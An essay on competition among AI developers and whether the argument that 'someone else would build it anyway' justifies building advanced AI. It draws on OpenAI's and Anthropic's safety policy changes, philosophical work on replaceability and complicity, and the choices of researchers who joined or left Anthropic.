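OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous abilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) added that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

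These conditions rule out copying the least careful company. But once a rival has released a dangerous system, a second one may add little to the overall risk, so OpenAI could meet the condition about overall risk when the world is already in more danger. If every developer had such a clause, each could justify a small cut in safety by pointing to someone else's, much as teams in the race model cut their safety a little at a time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious danger levels in it.

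Anthropic more openly changed its policy in response to competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures.

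In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by Semafor). The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic no longer promises on its own to have security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, and now only recommends it for the whole industry.

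Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons besides competition for changing its policy: tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the American government had turned against regulation, and no company could meet some of the highest security standards without outside help. Williams and Freund mention that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to pause.

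The policy also warns that a careful developer could pause while careless ones move ahead, though it says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed its promise because it expected that to happen. The expectation may be reasonable, but the change shows that competition can weaken a commitment before any rival has taken advantage of it.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If it has a clear lead, it will hold back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until the lead is gone. If all its competitors near that level have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall caution before going ahead. A player in an assurance game would make the second promise, but so could a player in a prisoner's dilemma who expected the conditions never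 to be met.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is the most dangerous case in the race model when teams know each other's capabilities, and the one in which a company would give up the most by promising to pause. Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other circumstances, and now says that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but the company would still decide at the time.

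Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy but later warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and think honesty about this is better than a promise the company won't keep. They also welcome its new reports on the overall risk from its models. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. Anthropic hasn't lowered any of its existing safeguards, so the change is better evidence that competition weakens promises about the future than that competition has already made Anthropic's models less safe.

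### When competition makes developers more careful

Anthropic hoped its original policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies try to match each other's safety measures. This happened to some extent. Within months of the policy's release in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have one. Some companies have also copied Anthropic's filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

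Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit, and governments were also pressing companies to publish such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to do so. Still, the dates fit Anthropic's account reasonably well, since OpenAI published its first framework five months before the summit. But if companies strengthened their policies because Anthropic had a strict one, they may weaken them now that Anthropic has relaxed its own.

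Competition probably improves safety more where customers can see the benefit. A bank will pay extra for an AI that doesn't leak its data, so developers have good reason to prevent leaks. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for a lower risk of extinction, because a catastrophe would kill a careful developer's customers along with everyone else. Some work serves both purposes, such as security that stops thieves from stealing a model, but the market gives developers little reward for work that only reduces the risk of extinction.

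Competition also has a benefit that the race model leaves out. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and also proposes shared safety standards. Merging all the teams into a single developer would end the race, but that developer might control superintelligence with nobody able to check it. Common standards could slow several developers at once while leaving them independent.

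### Is it really a race?

AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, and those behind have usually caught up within months. If this continues, a developer that spends an extra month on safety will lose some revenue but can still compete. The competition would be much more like a race, with a finish line and a winner, if the first superintelligence gave its owner a permanent advantage, as it does in the race model. Nobody knows whether it would, but a developer who believes it would has much more reason to hurry.

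Talk of a race can also help to create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned in 2018 that the language of an AI race was dangerous even if no race was under way. In the assurance game, two developers who would both prefer restraint will race if each is less than 58% sure that the other will hold back. An executive who keeps telling the public that rivals will never slow down may therefore persuade those rivals that he won't either.

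The word also implies that nobody can stop. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. But OpenAI decided to pause training and hold back its largest run, which shows that a company can slow down for at least a few weeks. A delay of years would be far more expensive, but that is a poor excuse for putting eight billion people at risk. A developer has a more serious defence if somebody else would build the same system anyway, because then slowing down would protect nobody.

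## Does it justify building AI that someone else would build it anyway?

This defence is the replaceability argument, which politicians have long used to excuse arms sales. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, the political theorist James Christensen recounts that Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, argued in effect that if Britain didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would.

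Joe Carlsmith made perhaps the most careful case of this kind for AI in November 2025, shortly before he started work at Anthropic. He concedes most of the Russian roulette objection. He puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and he thinks Anthropic itself could play a part in this. He doesn't think the cures and wealth AI could bring currently justify the risk, and he suspects that even a selfish person would do better to wait a few years while safety research improves. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it instead.

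Carlsmith concludes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to do this work now. But he doesn't think this means Anthropic should shut down alone. A leading developer can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, show governments examples of dangerous behaviour, and support regulation. If it left, its rivals would carry on. Carlsmith feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, though he adds that a fair comparison must include what its staff would do instead.

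He also rejects some versions of the argument, such as "other people will build it, and I want to be part of the action". He is wary of any case for Anthropic that depends on the company doing the right thing even when that would severely damage its business.

### When does a careful developer lower the risk?

Suppose that without a careful developer, some rival will build superintelligence with a 20% risk of extinction. If the careful developer takes part, it has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, and its own system would carry a 10% risk. If nothing else changes, the overall risk is

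(1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 20%) = 16.7%.

The careful developer has lowered the risk by 3.3 percentage points, which saves about 267 million lives in expectation. But one more competitor may also make the others hurry. If the rivals' risk rises to r, the careful developer still helps only if

(1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × r) < 20%,

so r has to stay below 25%. At exactly 25%, its presence achieves nothing. At 30%, it raises the overall risk to 23.3%.

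The careful developer may also cut corners to keep up. If its risk rises from 10% to 16%, the level of rival risk above which its presence does more harm than good falls from 25% to 22%. If it becomes as careless as the rivals originally were, any increase in their risk makes its presence harmful.

Building advanced AI may also shorten the time available for safety research by attracting money and talent to the field. Suppose that each year of research cuts every developer's risk by a tenth, as in some of Bostrom's scenarios. Losing a year would then raise a 10% risk to 11.1% and a 20% risk to 22.2%.

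| What happens | Careful developer's risk | Rivals' risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful developer stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| It takes part and nothing else changes | 10% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Its rivals hurry | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| It cuts corners | 16% | 20% | 18.7% |
| Everyone loses a year of research | 11.1% | 22.2% | 18.5% |
| It cuts corners and everyone loses a year | 17.8% | 22.2% | 20.7% |

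The careful developer still does some good after either cutting corners or losing a year, but the two together make the world more dangerous than it would have been without that developer. Nobody can measure these figures for real companies, and a change of a few points can reverse the answer. The people best placed to estimate them also tend to own shares in the company. Carlsmith says he is less sure than he would like to be that Anthropic does more good than harm.

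### The chemist's excuse

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the replaceability argument in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says that somebody else would take the job if he didn't. Glover observes that this excuse, if it is a good one, would cover almost any crime, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

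Still, Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he can't simply dismiss the scientist's point. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College teaching notes on the essay, explains that on his view, an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he doubts that such acts are as common as people claim.

One reason is that people treat small effects as nothing. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The following week their consciences trouble them, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the 100 plates. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm. Similarly, a developer that deprives the world of two weeks of safety research can't dismiss that loss as nothing if a dozen others are doing the same.

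Refusing also has side effects. A scientist who turns the job down on principle may make the work less respectable among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. One who accepts the job for subtle reasons may get used to deceiving people. Glover admits, though, that the side effects sometimes favour accepting.

Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes a similar case. George is a chemist who needs work to support his young family. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such objection and would probably pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams doubts that answer because it treats George's deepest commitments as just one more item to weigh, and because he thinks people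 have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

Glover replies that other people may suffer so that George can keep his hands clean. He also thinks we easily confuse admiring someone who refuses with believing that the refusal was right. His reply seems strong if the numbers in the example above are correct, because a developer that left the race to keep its hands clean would raise everyone's risk of death from 16.7% to 20%.

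But one important difference between George and a developer is that the laboratory has only one vacancy, so the keener chemist doesn't get the job if George takes it. An AI company that enters the race doesn't take another company's place. Anthropic's arrival, for example, didn't remove OpenAI.

The other difference is that George can do good by doing his job poorly. Glover mentions a scientist who works just hard enough to avoid being fired. A careful AI developer has to be very good at the dangerous work, because a company that falls far behind won't build superintelligence first and will probably have less influence on the companies that might.

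### Replacing a rival or adding to the danger

Some real cases are much closer to George's. Talisman, a Canadian oil company, owned part of a venture in Sudan that provided revenue to a government fighting a brutal civil war. Human rights campaigners pressed Talisman to leave, and in 2003 it sold its share to India's state oil company. The share could have only one owner at a time, so Talisman's departure let in a company that the campaigners had less influence over.

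Christensen, in *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, examines a less clear-cut case: British arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. British politicians said the sales gave them influence, which they used to make the Saudi bombing campaign less brutal. Another supplier might not have tried to do this. Christensen points out that the likely alternative supplier already armed the Saudis, so Britain's sales replaced only some of that country's sales.

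Christensen thinks arming an oppressive government is wrong unless the seller can show otherwise, so uncertainty about what a replacement seller would do counts against the seller. To justify its sales to the Saudis, Britain would have to use its influence to do more good than a replacement would, by enough to offset any harm the sales caused. The sales might have kept prices down and so let the Saudis buy more weapons. They also weakened a new treaty on the arms trade and signalled to other brutal governments that they could behave the same way. Britain also lost the chance to join Germany and Denmark in pressing other sellers to stop. Christensen concludes that the sales aren't justified by the argument that someone else would have made them. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), Christensen adds that arms sales to oppressive governments often do leave those governments' victims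 worse off.

Besides comparing its own 10% risk with a rival's 20%, a developer that applied this test would have to count the pressure it puts on rivals, the respectability it lends to the race, and what its staff could have achieved by opposing the race from outside. Being unable to estimate these wouldn't entitle it to assume that building the AI was justified.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

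*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives a reason to think that a careful developer could act wrongly even if a rival was certain to cause extinction whatever the developer did. In one of Parfit's examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

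In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves a third person's life in the only way possible, which kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought that Y acts rightly and that X is the real murderer. Y acted only because the man had been poisoned, so the man would have lived if X alone had acted differently.

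A developer that would stop if its rivals did is more like Y in the poisoning case, while one that would carry on anyway is more like one of the shooters. The replaceability argument therefore depends on what a developer would do if its rivals stopped. A developer's support for binding rules doesn't show which kind it is, because both kinds have reason to want them.

In his rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew his earlier appeal to the effects of what groups do, writing that it was a mistake to think we ever need it. On that view, a developer only has to consider the difference its own acts make. But this may not help the developer much in practice. A shooter can rarely be sure that the other shooter will fire and hit, so each shot still makes the victim's death more likely. Developers are in a similar position, because none can be sure that a rival will succeed.

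### Is it the lesser evil?

In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people think this is permissible, although it would normally be wrong. The hiker has a lesser-evil justification. This usually requires that the threat is real, that there is no better way to avoid it, and that the act does much less harm than it prevents. It also matters that the hiker didn't create the emergency.

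The threat from other developers is real, since several rich companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. But it depends on people's decisions, which can change. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet the project continued. A developer that justifies its work by the threat from rivals should keep checking that the threat still exists.

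Developers have more trouble showing that they have no better option. A company could stay slightly behind the most capable models and still do a lot of useful safety research without setting the pace. It could also stop building models, publish its safety research and campaign for a halt. Carlsmith replies that safety research matters as well as restraint, and that people inside the companies can promote both. Staying behind also gives up the chance of winning, which provided the whole benefit in the example above. This is a fair reply for a developer that really would build a much safer system, but not for one whose main contribution is research it could do a few months behind the leaders.

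Proportion is easier to calculate. In the example, the careful developer has a 3.3% chance of causing extinction itself, and it lowers the chance that a rival does so from 20% to 13.3%. On average, it saves two lives for each one it takes, but many people would refuse to kill one person to save two others.

A case from Christensen supports the developer's argument. A terrorist is running into a crowded market, and Chris could shoot him, but only by causing more harm to bystanders than the shot could justify. Anne throws Chris her gun because she knows that Ben will otherwise throw him a less accurate one. Christensen thinks Anne acts permissibly, partly because the people endangered by her gun would also have been in danger from Ben's. The careful developer could likewise say that it is lowering the same risk for everyone rather than sacrificing some people for others. If so, a two-to-one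 ratio may be enough. However, unlike Anne, who has no time to ask the people in the market what they want, AI developers have had years to ask the public.

Critics of the companies sometimes offer a harsher comparison. If several gangs were planning to murder Bob, nobody would let a gentler gang join in on the grounds that its plot was less likely to succeed. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the gangs intend to kill and AI developers don't. But it does show why a lower chance of disaster may not be enough to justify joining in, since Bob might reasonably prefer someone who tried to stop the gangs.

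Developers differ in how much they did to create the emergency. The company that started a race has the weakest excuse, but later entrants may also have made it faster. Suppose the careful developer's entry raised its rivals' risk from 20% to 28%, and the rivals won't slow down again if it leaves. The overall risk is 22% with the developer in the race, so it should never have entered, but leaving now would raise the risk to 28%. Someone who carelessly starts a fire may still break down a neighbour's door to rescue the people inside. Similarly, a developer could be right to continue and still be to blame for the danger it is trying to reduce.

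### What if every developer says the same?

Häggström thinks the belief that "someone else will" helps explain the race but doesn't excuse it. He says this belief, combined with commercial pressure, leads companies to behave like players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He quotes Sam Altman saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". This isn't always true. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person, though this is probably possible. Superintelligence would be much harder to prevent, because it could bring far more money and power than human cloning.

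Believing the prediction can also help make it true. Altman's belief that somebody would develop AI anyway helped lead to OpenAI, which then gave others a reason to found rivals. Glover calls such feedback a "spiral", and gives the example of a small political party that loses votes because people think it can't win. He warns that it is often hard to tell where a spiral begins, so a company can't safely assume its own entry or exit is too small to start one.

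Each developer can also believe that it is the careful one. Suppose three equally capable developers each put their own risk at 10% and the others' at 20%. Each calculates that taking part lowers the overall risk from 20% to 16.7%. They can't all be right. If the true figure is the same for all three, none of them lowers the risk, and together they may bring the danger sooner. A developer should therefore rely on outside evidence that it is safer than its rivals, not on its own good intentions.

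This doesn't show that each developer should act as it would want all developers to act. Glover finds the question "What if everyone did that?" a poor guide. A country that disarmed because it would be good if every country did might be destroyed by one that hadn't.

If developers reason in similar ways, each might treat its own decision as a sign of what the others will decide. A developer that held back would then have some reason to expect the rest to hold back too. Carlsmith takes this kind of reasoning seriously, but he doesn't think it requires Anthropic to stop. He says some of its present and potential rivals have expressed views and intentions that suggest they would charge ahead whatever anyone else did. Their decisions don't depend on reasoning like Anthropic's, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't suggest that they would hold back too.

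Carlsmith's answer is convincing about those rivals, but it doesn't show that nobody would respond. Even if one of five companies were determined to carry on, the other four could slow the race by stopping together, and governments could then concentrate on the fifth. Carlsmith supports a global ban, which would be one form of capability restraint (slowing or halting the growth of AI abilities). So his answer supports continuing only while no such ban is available.

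### What a public exit might change

Some critics think Anthropic could do much more good by publicly quitting AI development. No company has ever closed such a valuable business because it feared causing human extinction. The announcement might alarm governments and lead researchers at other companies to question their own work.

In the worked example, leaving raises the risk from 16.7% to 20% if nobody responds. Suppose there is a chance p that the announcement leads to rules that halve the rivals' risk to 10%. The overall risk after leaving is then

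20% − (p × 10%),

which is lower than 16.7% only if p is greater than one in three. If the rules would cut the risk to 2%, a chance of about 19% would be enough.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, treats this as a political judgement. He said he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of trying to. If he couldn't tell whether it was dangerous, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. He would ask people who understand policy and other companies whether an announcement would create support for regulation, or people would laugh at the "safety doomers" and carry on.

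One company's exit would probably have less than a one-in-three chance of producing strict rules if nobody had prepared for it. The chance would be higher if other companies had already promised to follow, or if a government had a law ready. A company can only leave once with full effect, so it makes some sense to wait until people will listen. The danger is that it always finds a reason to wait. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone and turn to advocacy or public safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

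### What about China?

Defenders of the race often say that if American companies slowed down, China would build superintelligence first. This argument deserves to be taken seriously. In 2017, the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. An authoritarian government could use superintelligence to watch and control its citizens far more closely than any government can today.

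Agreements with authoritarian governments can also fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The American government would be taking a serious risk if it agreed to stop developing advanced AI without a reliable way to check that China had stopped too.

But people have exaggerated this sort of threat before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. Häggström argues that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. China was one of 28 countries that acknowledged in 2023 that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in 2025 it proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. These steps required little sacrifice,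 so they are weak evidence of what China would give up, but they suggest it is too early to assume that it would refuse any deal.

Chinese developers have also tended to trail American ones by some months and to learn from their work. An American slowdown would therefore probably slow Chinese developers too, though perhaps not for long.

The argument is also about who would control a superintelligence, which matters only if someone can control it. Suppose that a slower American effort carries a 10% risk of extinction and gives China an even chance of winning, while a faster one carries a 20% risk but cuts China's chance to one in five. Count extinction as 0, survival after an American victory as 1, and survival after a Chinese victory as v. The slower effort is better if

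0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5v) > 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2v),

which is true if v is greater than about 0.66. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to lead to permanent global tyranny might put v much lower than that and choose to hurry. Someone who expects life to be worse but still well worth living would choose the slower effort. A farmer in Bolivia might see little difference between the two victories, in which case the extra risk of extinction would bring him almost nothing. Both governments would also do better with an enforceable agreement that lowered the risk without handing victory to either.

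Chinese developers can make the same argument about the United States, and a Chinese official who heard American politicians promise to win the race might find it persuasive. Other authoritarian states are a weaker reason to hurry for now. Russia has far less computing power, and the Gulf monarchies rely on American chips, which the US government could stop companies from selling to them.

Governments can also respond to the threat by slowing their rivals instead of racing them. The Dutch company ASML is so far the only one able to make the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government doesn't let it sell them to China. This has made Chinese developers' work harder, though it hasn't stopped them. ASML couldn't truthfully say that someone else would supply the machines if it didn't. An engineer at an AI company has a stronger case for making that argument about their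 own work, because the company can usually find a replacement within weeks.

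## May someone who accepts the objection work for a developer?

An engineer still has to decide whether to work for an AI company, even if the company could replace them within weeks. Two people who accept much of the objection made different choices. Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, although he thinks no private company should be able to impose this risk on everyone. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the AI industry.

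### Carlsmith joins, Coxon leaves

Carlsmith had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk and other causes, where he led research on how dangerous advanced AI might be. Anthropic hired him to help design the character of its model, Claude, and the written principles for how Claude should behave. He stood to make a good deal of money from Anthropic shares and to lose some of his independence as a public writer.

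Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

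Axios' *Scoop* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He kept his OpenAI shares, which would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct, since he told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected it to, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

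Several colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%. The safety researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Even Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, objects that they agreed only about the danger. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei had just written in an essay that slowing down didn't mean halting training.

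The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that Coxon and Hubinger both know the argument that stopping would hand the lead to somebody less worried, but only Hubinger decided that it was a good enough reason to keep working.

### What makes someone complicit?

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the replies to Coxon. In one, Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that her peers commonly shared his fears and that nobody had a viable scientific plan for handling AI that improves itself. Zeteo asked whether she bore some personal responsibility for the mess. Philosophers call this kind of responsibility complicity, which means involvement in a wrong that somebody else commits.

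On the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz's account of complicity, a person is accountable for what a group does if they intend to do their part in it, even if their part makes no difference. One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, where each airman could truthfully say that the city would have burned without him.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz blurs the difference between taking part in a wrong and contributing to it. A getaway driver takes part in a bank robbery, whereas a man who sells the gang a car, knowing what it is for, contributes to someone else's robbery. In a later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to another person's wrong, so someone can be complicit without wanting the wrong to happen.

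Their account also treats complicity as a matter of degree. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives their formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S).

Here R is how freely and knowingly the person acted, B is how bad the main wrong is, C is how much the person contributed, and S is how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but not to blame, because his R is zero.

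The size of C depends partly on how central the contribution is, how close it comes to the final harm and whether anyone can reverse it. The contribution doesn't have to be necessary. A back-up assassin contributes even if the first one hits the target, because the first might have missed. An engineer can therefore be complicit even if someone else would have taken the job, though being easy to replace presumably makes C smaller.

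### A pretraining researcher, a safety researcher and a cook

If the objection is right, the people who run the company commit the main wrong, which is exposing everyone to a serious chance of death without their permission. The table applies the formula to three employees, with B set at 1. The scores are invented, so only their order is meaningful.

| | R | C | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
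| Safety researcher | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cook in the staff canteen | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |

The pretraining researcher makes the models more capable, which is what makes them dangerous. He shares the company's aim of building superintelligence, though he doesn't want anyone to die. If he also helps plan the work, he may be one of the main wrongdoers rather than merely complicit. Kutz would reach a similar verdict, because the researcher intends to do his part in the project.

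The safety researcher's contribution is harder to judge. Teaching a model to follow instructions also makes it easier to sell, and a reassuring report from her may bring a launch forward. But if she finds dangerous behaviour and persuades the company to delay, she reduces the risk, and her C might be zero. On Kutz's view, the answer depends on whether she means to take part in building superintelligence or to restrain the people who build it, and many safety researchers probably mean to do both.

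A cook at an AI company feeds people who would otherwise eat somewhere else, and may know little about AI. But other employees whom companies class as support, such as a recruiter who hires pretraining researchers or a lobbyist who defeats a safety law, could easily contribute more to the danger than most safety researchers do.

Accepting the objection makes a person more blameworthy on this account, because R includes knowing that the work is wrong. Carlsmith can't plead ignorance the way a colleague who reasonably thinks AI is safe could. Refusing to look into the danger doesn't make a person less blameworthy, because Lepora and Goodin treat culpable ignorance like knowledge. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) explains this part of their account.

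Stanbury and colleagues apply the account to fertility doctors whose clinics push expensive extras that don't work. They argue that a complicit doctor always bears some blame, but whether she is to blame overall depends on how she responds. She could challenge the practice, reduce her own part in it, or openly explain why she stays while raising her concerns, but a token gesture isn't enough. A doctor who never offers the extras but stays silent while colleagues do isn't complicit, though she also has a responsibility to act. By the same standard, a safety researcher whose own work is harmless should still speak up about what the pretraining team is doing.

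Complicity can also be the lesser evil. Lepora and Goodin consider aid workers who have to supply a warlord to feed starving people. They think the aid workers may be right to do this but should admit that they are contributing to a wrong, rather than claim that good intentions make them innocent.

### Carlsmith's reasons

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he doesn't base his decision to work there on that judgment. He starts by assuming that an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so people who join a harmful company should expect to do harm. But a particular employee's work can still have the opposite effect to the company's.

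Suppose a company with 5,000 staff raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point. That is 80 million deaths in expectation, or 16,000 for each employee if they all contribute equally. A safety researcher who adds her share to the danger does more good than harm if her own research lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 500,000. That doesn't sound like much to ask of a good researcher. She should also compare the job with what she could achieve elsewhere, and Carlsmith says much of his doubt about joining a developer concerned this comparison.

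Some useful work is hard to do from outside a developer. Only Anthropic can decide what principles to train Claude on, and Carlsmith had written for years about how to make advanced AI safe without seeing how developers work in practice. He acknowledges a serious objection to his own project, which is that telling an AI not to take over the world is easy but getting it to obey is hard, so better written principles may do little about the main danger. He thinks the work is worth trying anyway because these systems will have increasing influence on society.

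A job with good effects could still be wrong to take. If the safety researcher causes 16,000 deaths in expectation and prevents 20,000, she saves 4,000 lives on balance, but many people would refuse to kill even to save more lives. Bernard Williams's chemist, George, had a similar reason to turn down a job in weapons research. Carlsmith recognises that whether such work is permissible is a further question, and he doesn't try to settle it in general. He relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Hubinger, are right to work where they do.

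This seems the weakest step in his case. Intuitions about people one knows and respects are likely to be generous, and someone who had never met Hubinger might not share them. A safety researcher would have a stronger defence in the careful developer's argument that lowering a risk everyone shares doesn't sacrifice some people for others. But only employees whose own work lowers the risk can use that argument, which excludes most of the staff.

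### Credibility, colleagues and shares

When a well-known critic of AI joins a developer, outsiders may conclude that the company is safer than it is. Carlsmith published his reasons for joining Anthropic partly to prevent this. He said he was more worried about misalignment than the typical person there, and that he wouldn't see it as his job to defend the company. But far more people will hear that he joined than will read his reservations.

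Staying can also lend credibility to a warning. In paddo's view, Coxon's posts spread so widely because people still employed by the companies confirmed them. Jan Leike's similar message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million views. Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public had already turned against data centres by September 2026, and that a popular claim can gain believers simply because people keep repeating it. Both explanations may be true. If paddo is even partly right, Coxon's resignation was effective because Hubinger and others hadn't resigned.

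Another worry is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care most about AI safety. They may come to think alike, hesitate to criticise their employer or friends, and leave governments and nonprofits short of expertise. Carlsmith accepts that his move makes this worse. He went because he thought doing his particular job at Anthropic would suit him much better than doing it anywhere else.

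New employees also tend to adopt their colleagues' views. Carlsmith had already published his main opinions about AI, so he and others can check whether those opinions drift, and he plans to keep talking to people who disagree with him. He doesn't rule out moving towards his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.

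Shares create a more direct conflict of interest. Suppose an employee owns $4 million of her company's shares, and her evaluation of a new model could cause a delay that would cut the share price by a quarter. An honest report might cost her $1 million. After Carlsmith announced his move, one critic argued that anyone who helps judge whether Claude is safe should avoid having a huge financial stake in the answer.

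Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but decided to accept the shares for now. He wanted to give some of the money away, but he also cared about helping his family, perhaps having children, and being free to choose later jobs. He said he might give up the shares if his role or the situation changed. Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half his shares to charity, said he never noticed them affecting his advice. A reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, which is the usual reason for rules about conflicts of interest. A pledge doesn't remove the conflict either, because a donor who cares about a charity doesn't want it to lose money.

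The best argument for holding shares is that an employee who recommends an expensive delay may persuade colleagues more easily if she will lose money too. But she will look less independent to outsiders, whom the company is putting at risk without asking them. It seems better for someone whose judgement could stop a launch to take her pay in cash rather than shares.

### Should people stigmatise the work?

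The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that critics should morally condemn the people who build advanced AI and make them social outcasts. He thinks that if critics say researchers are endangering everyone's children but still socialise with them as usual, the public will assume that the danger isn't real. He adds that a decade of friendly persuasion, including sending worried people to work inside the companies, has failed to slow AI down. Movements against slavery and landmines used stigma. Miller also doubts that officials would enforce a ban on superintelligence unless they thought the work was wrong. He would forgive those who left the companies and told the public what they knew.

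Some people who share Miller's alarm object to calling researchers evil. A person can do something terrible without having a bad character, and the accusation may end conversations that could change the person's mind. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said comparisons with Nazi officials didn't make him want to talk to the people making them. Others replied that AI researchers can easily ignore strangers' contempt, and that campaigns usually work better when they target companies and governments.

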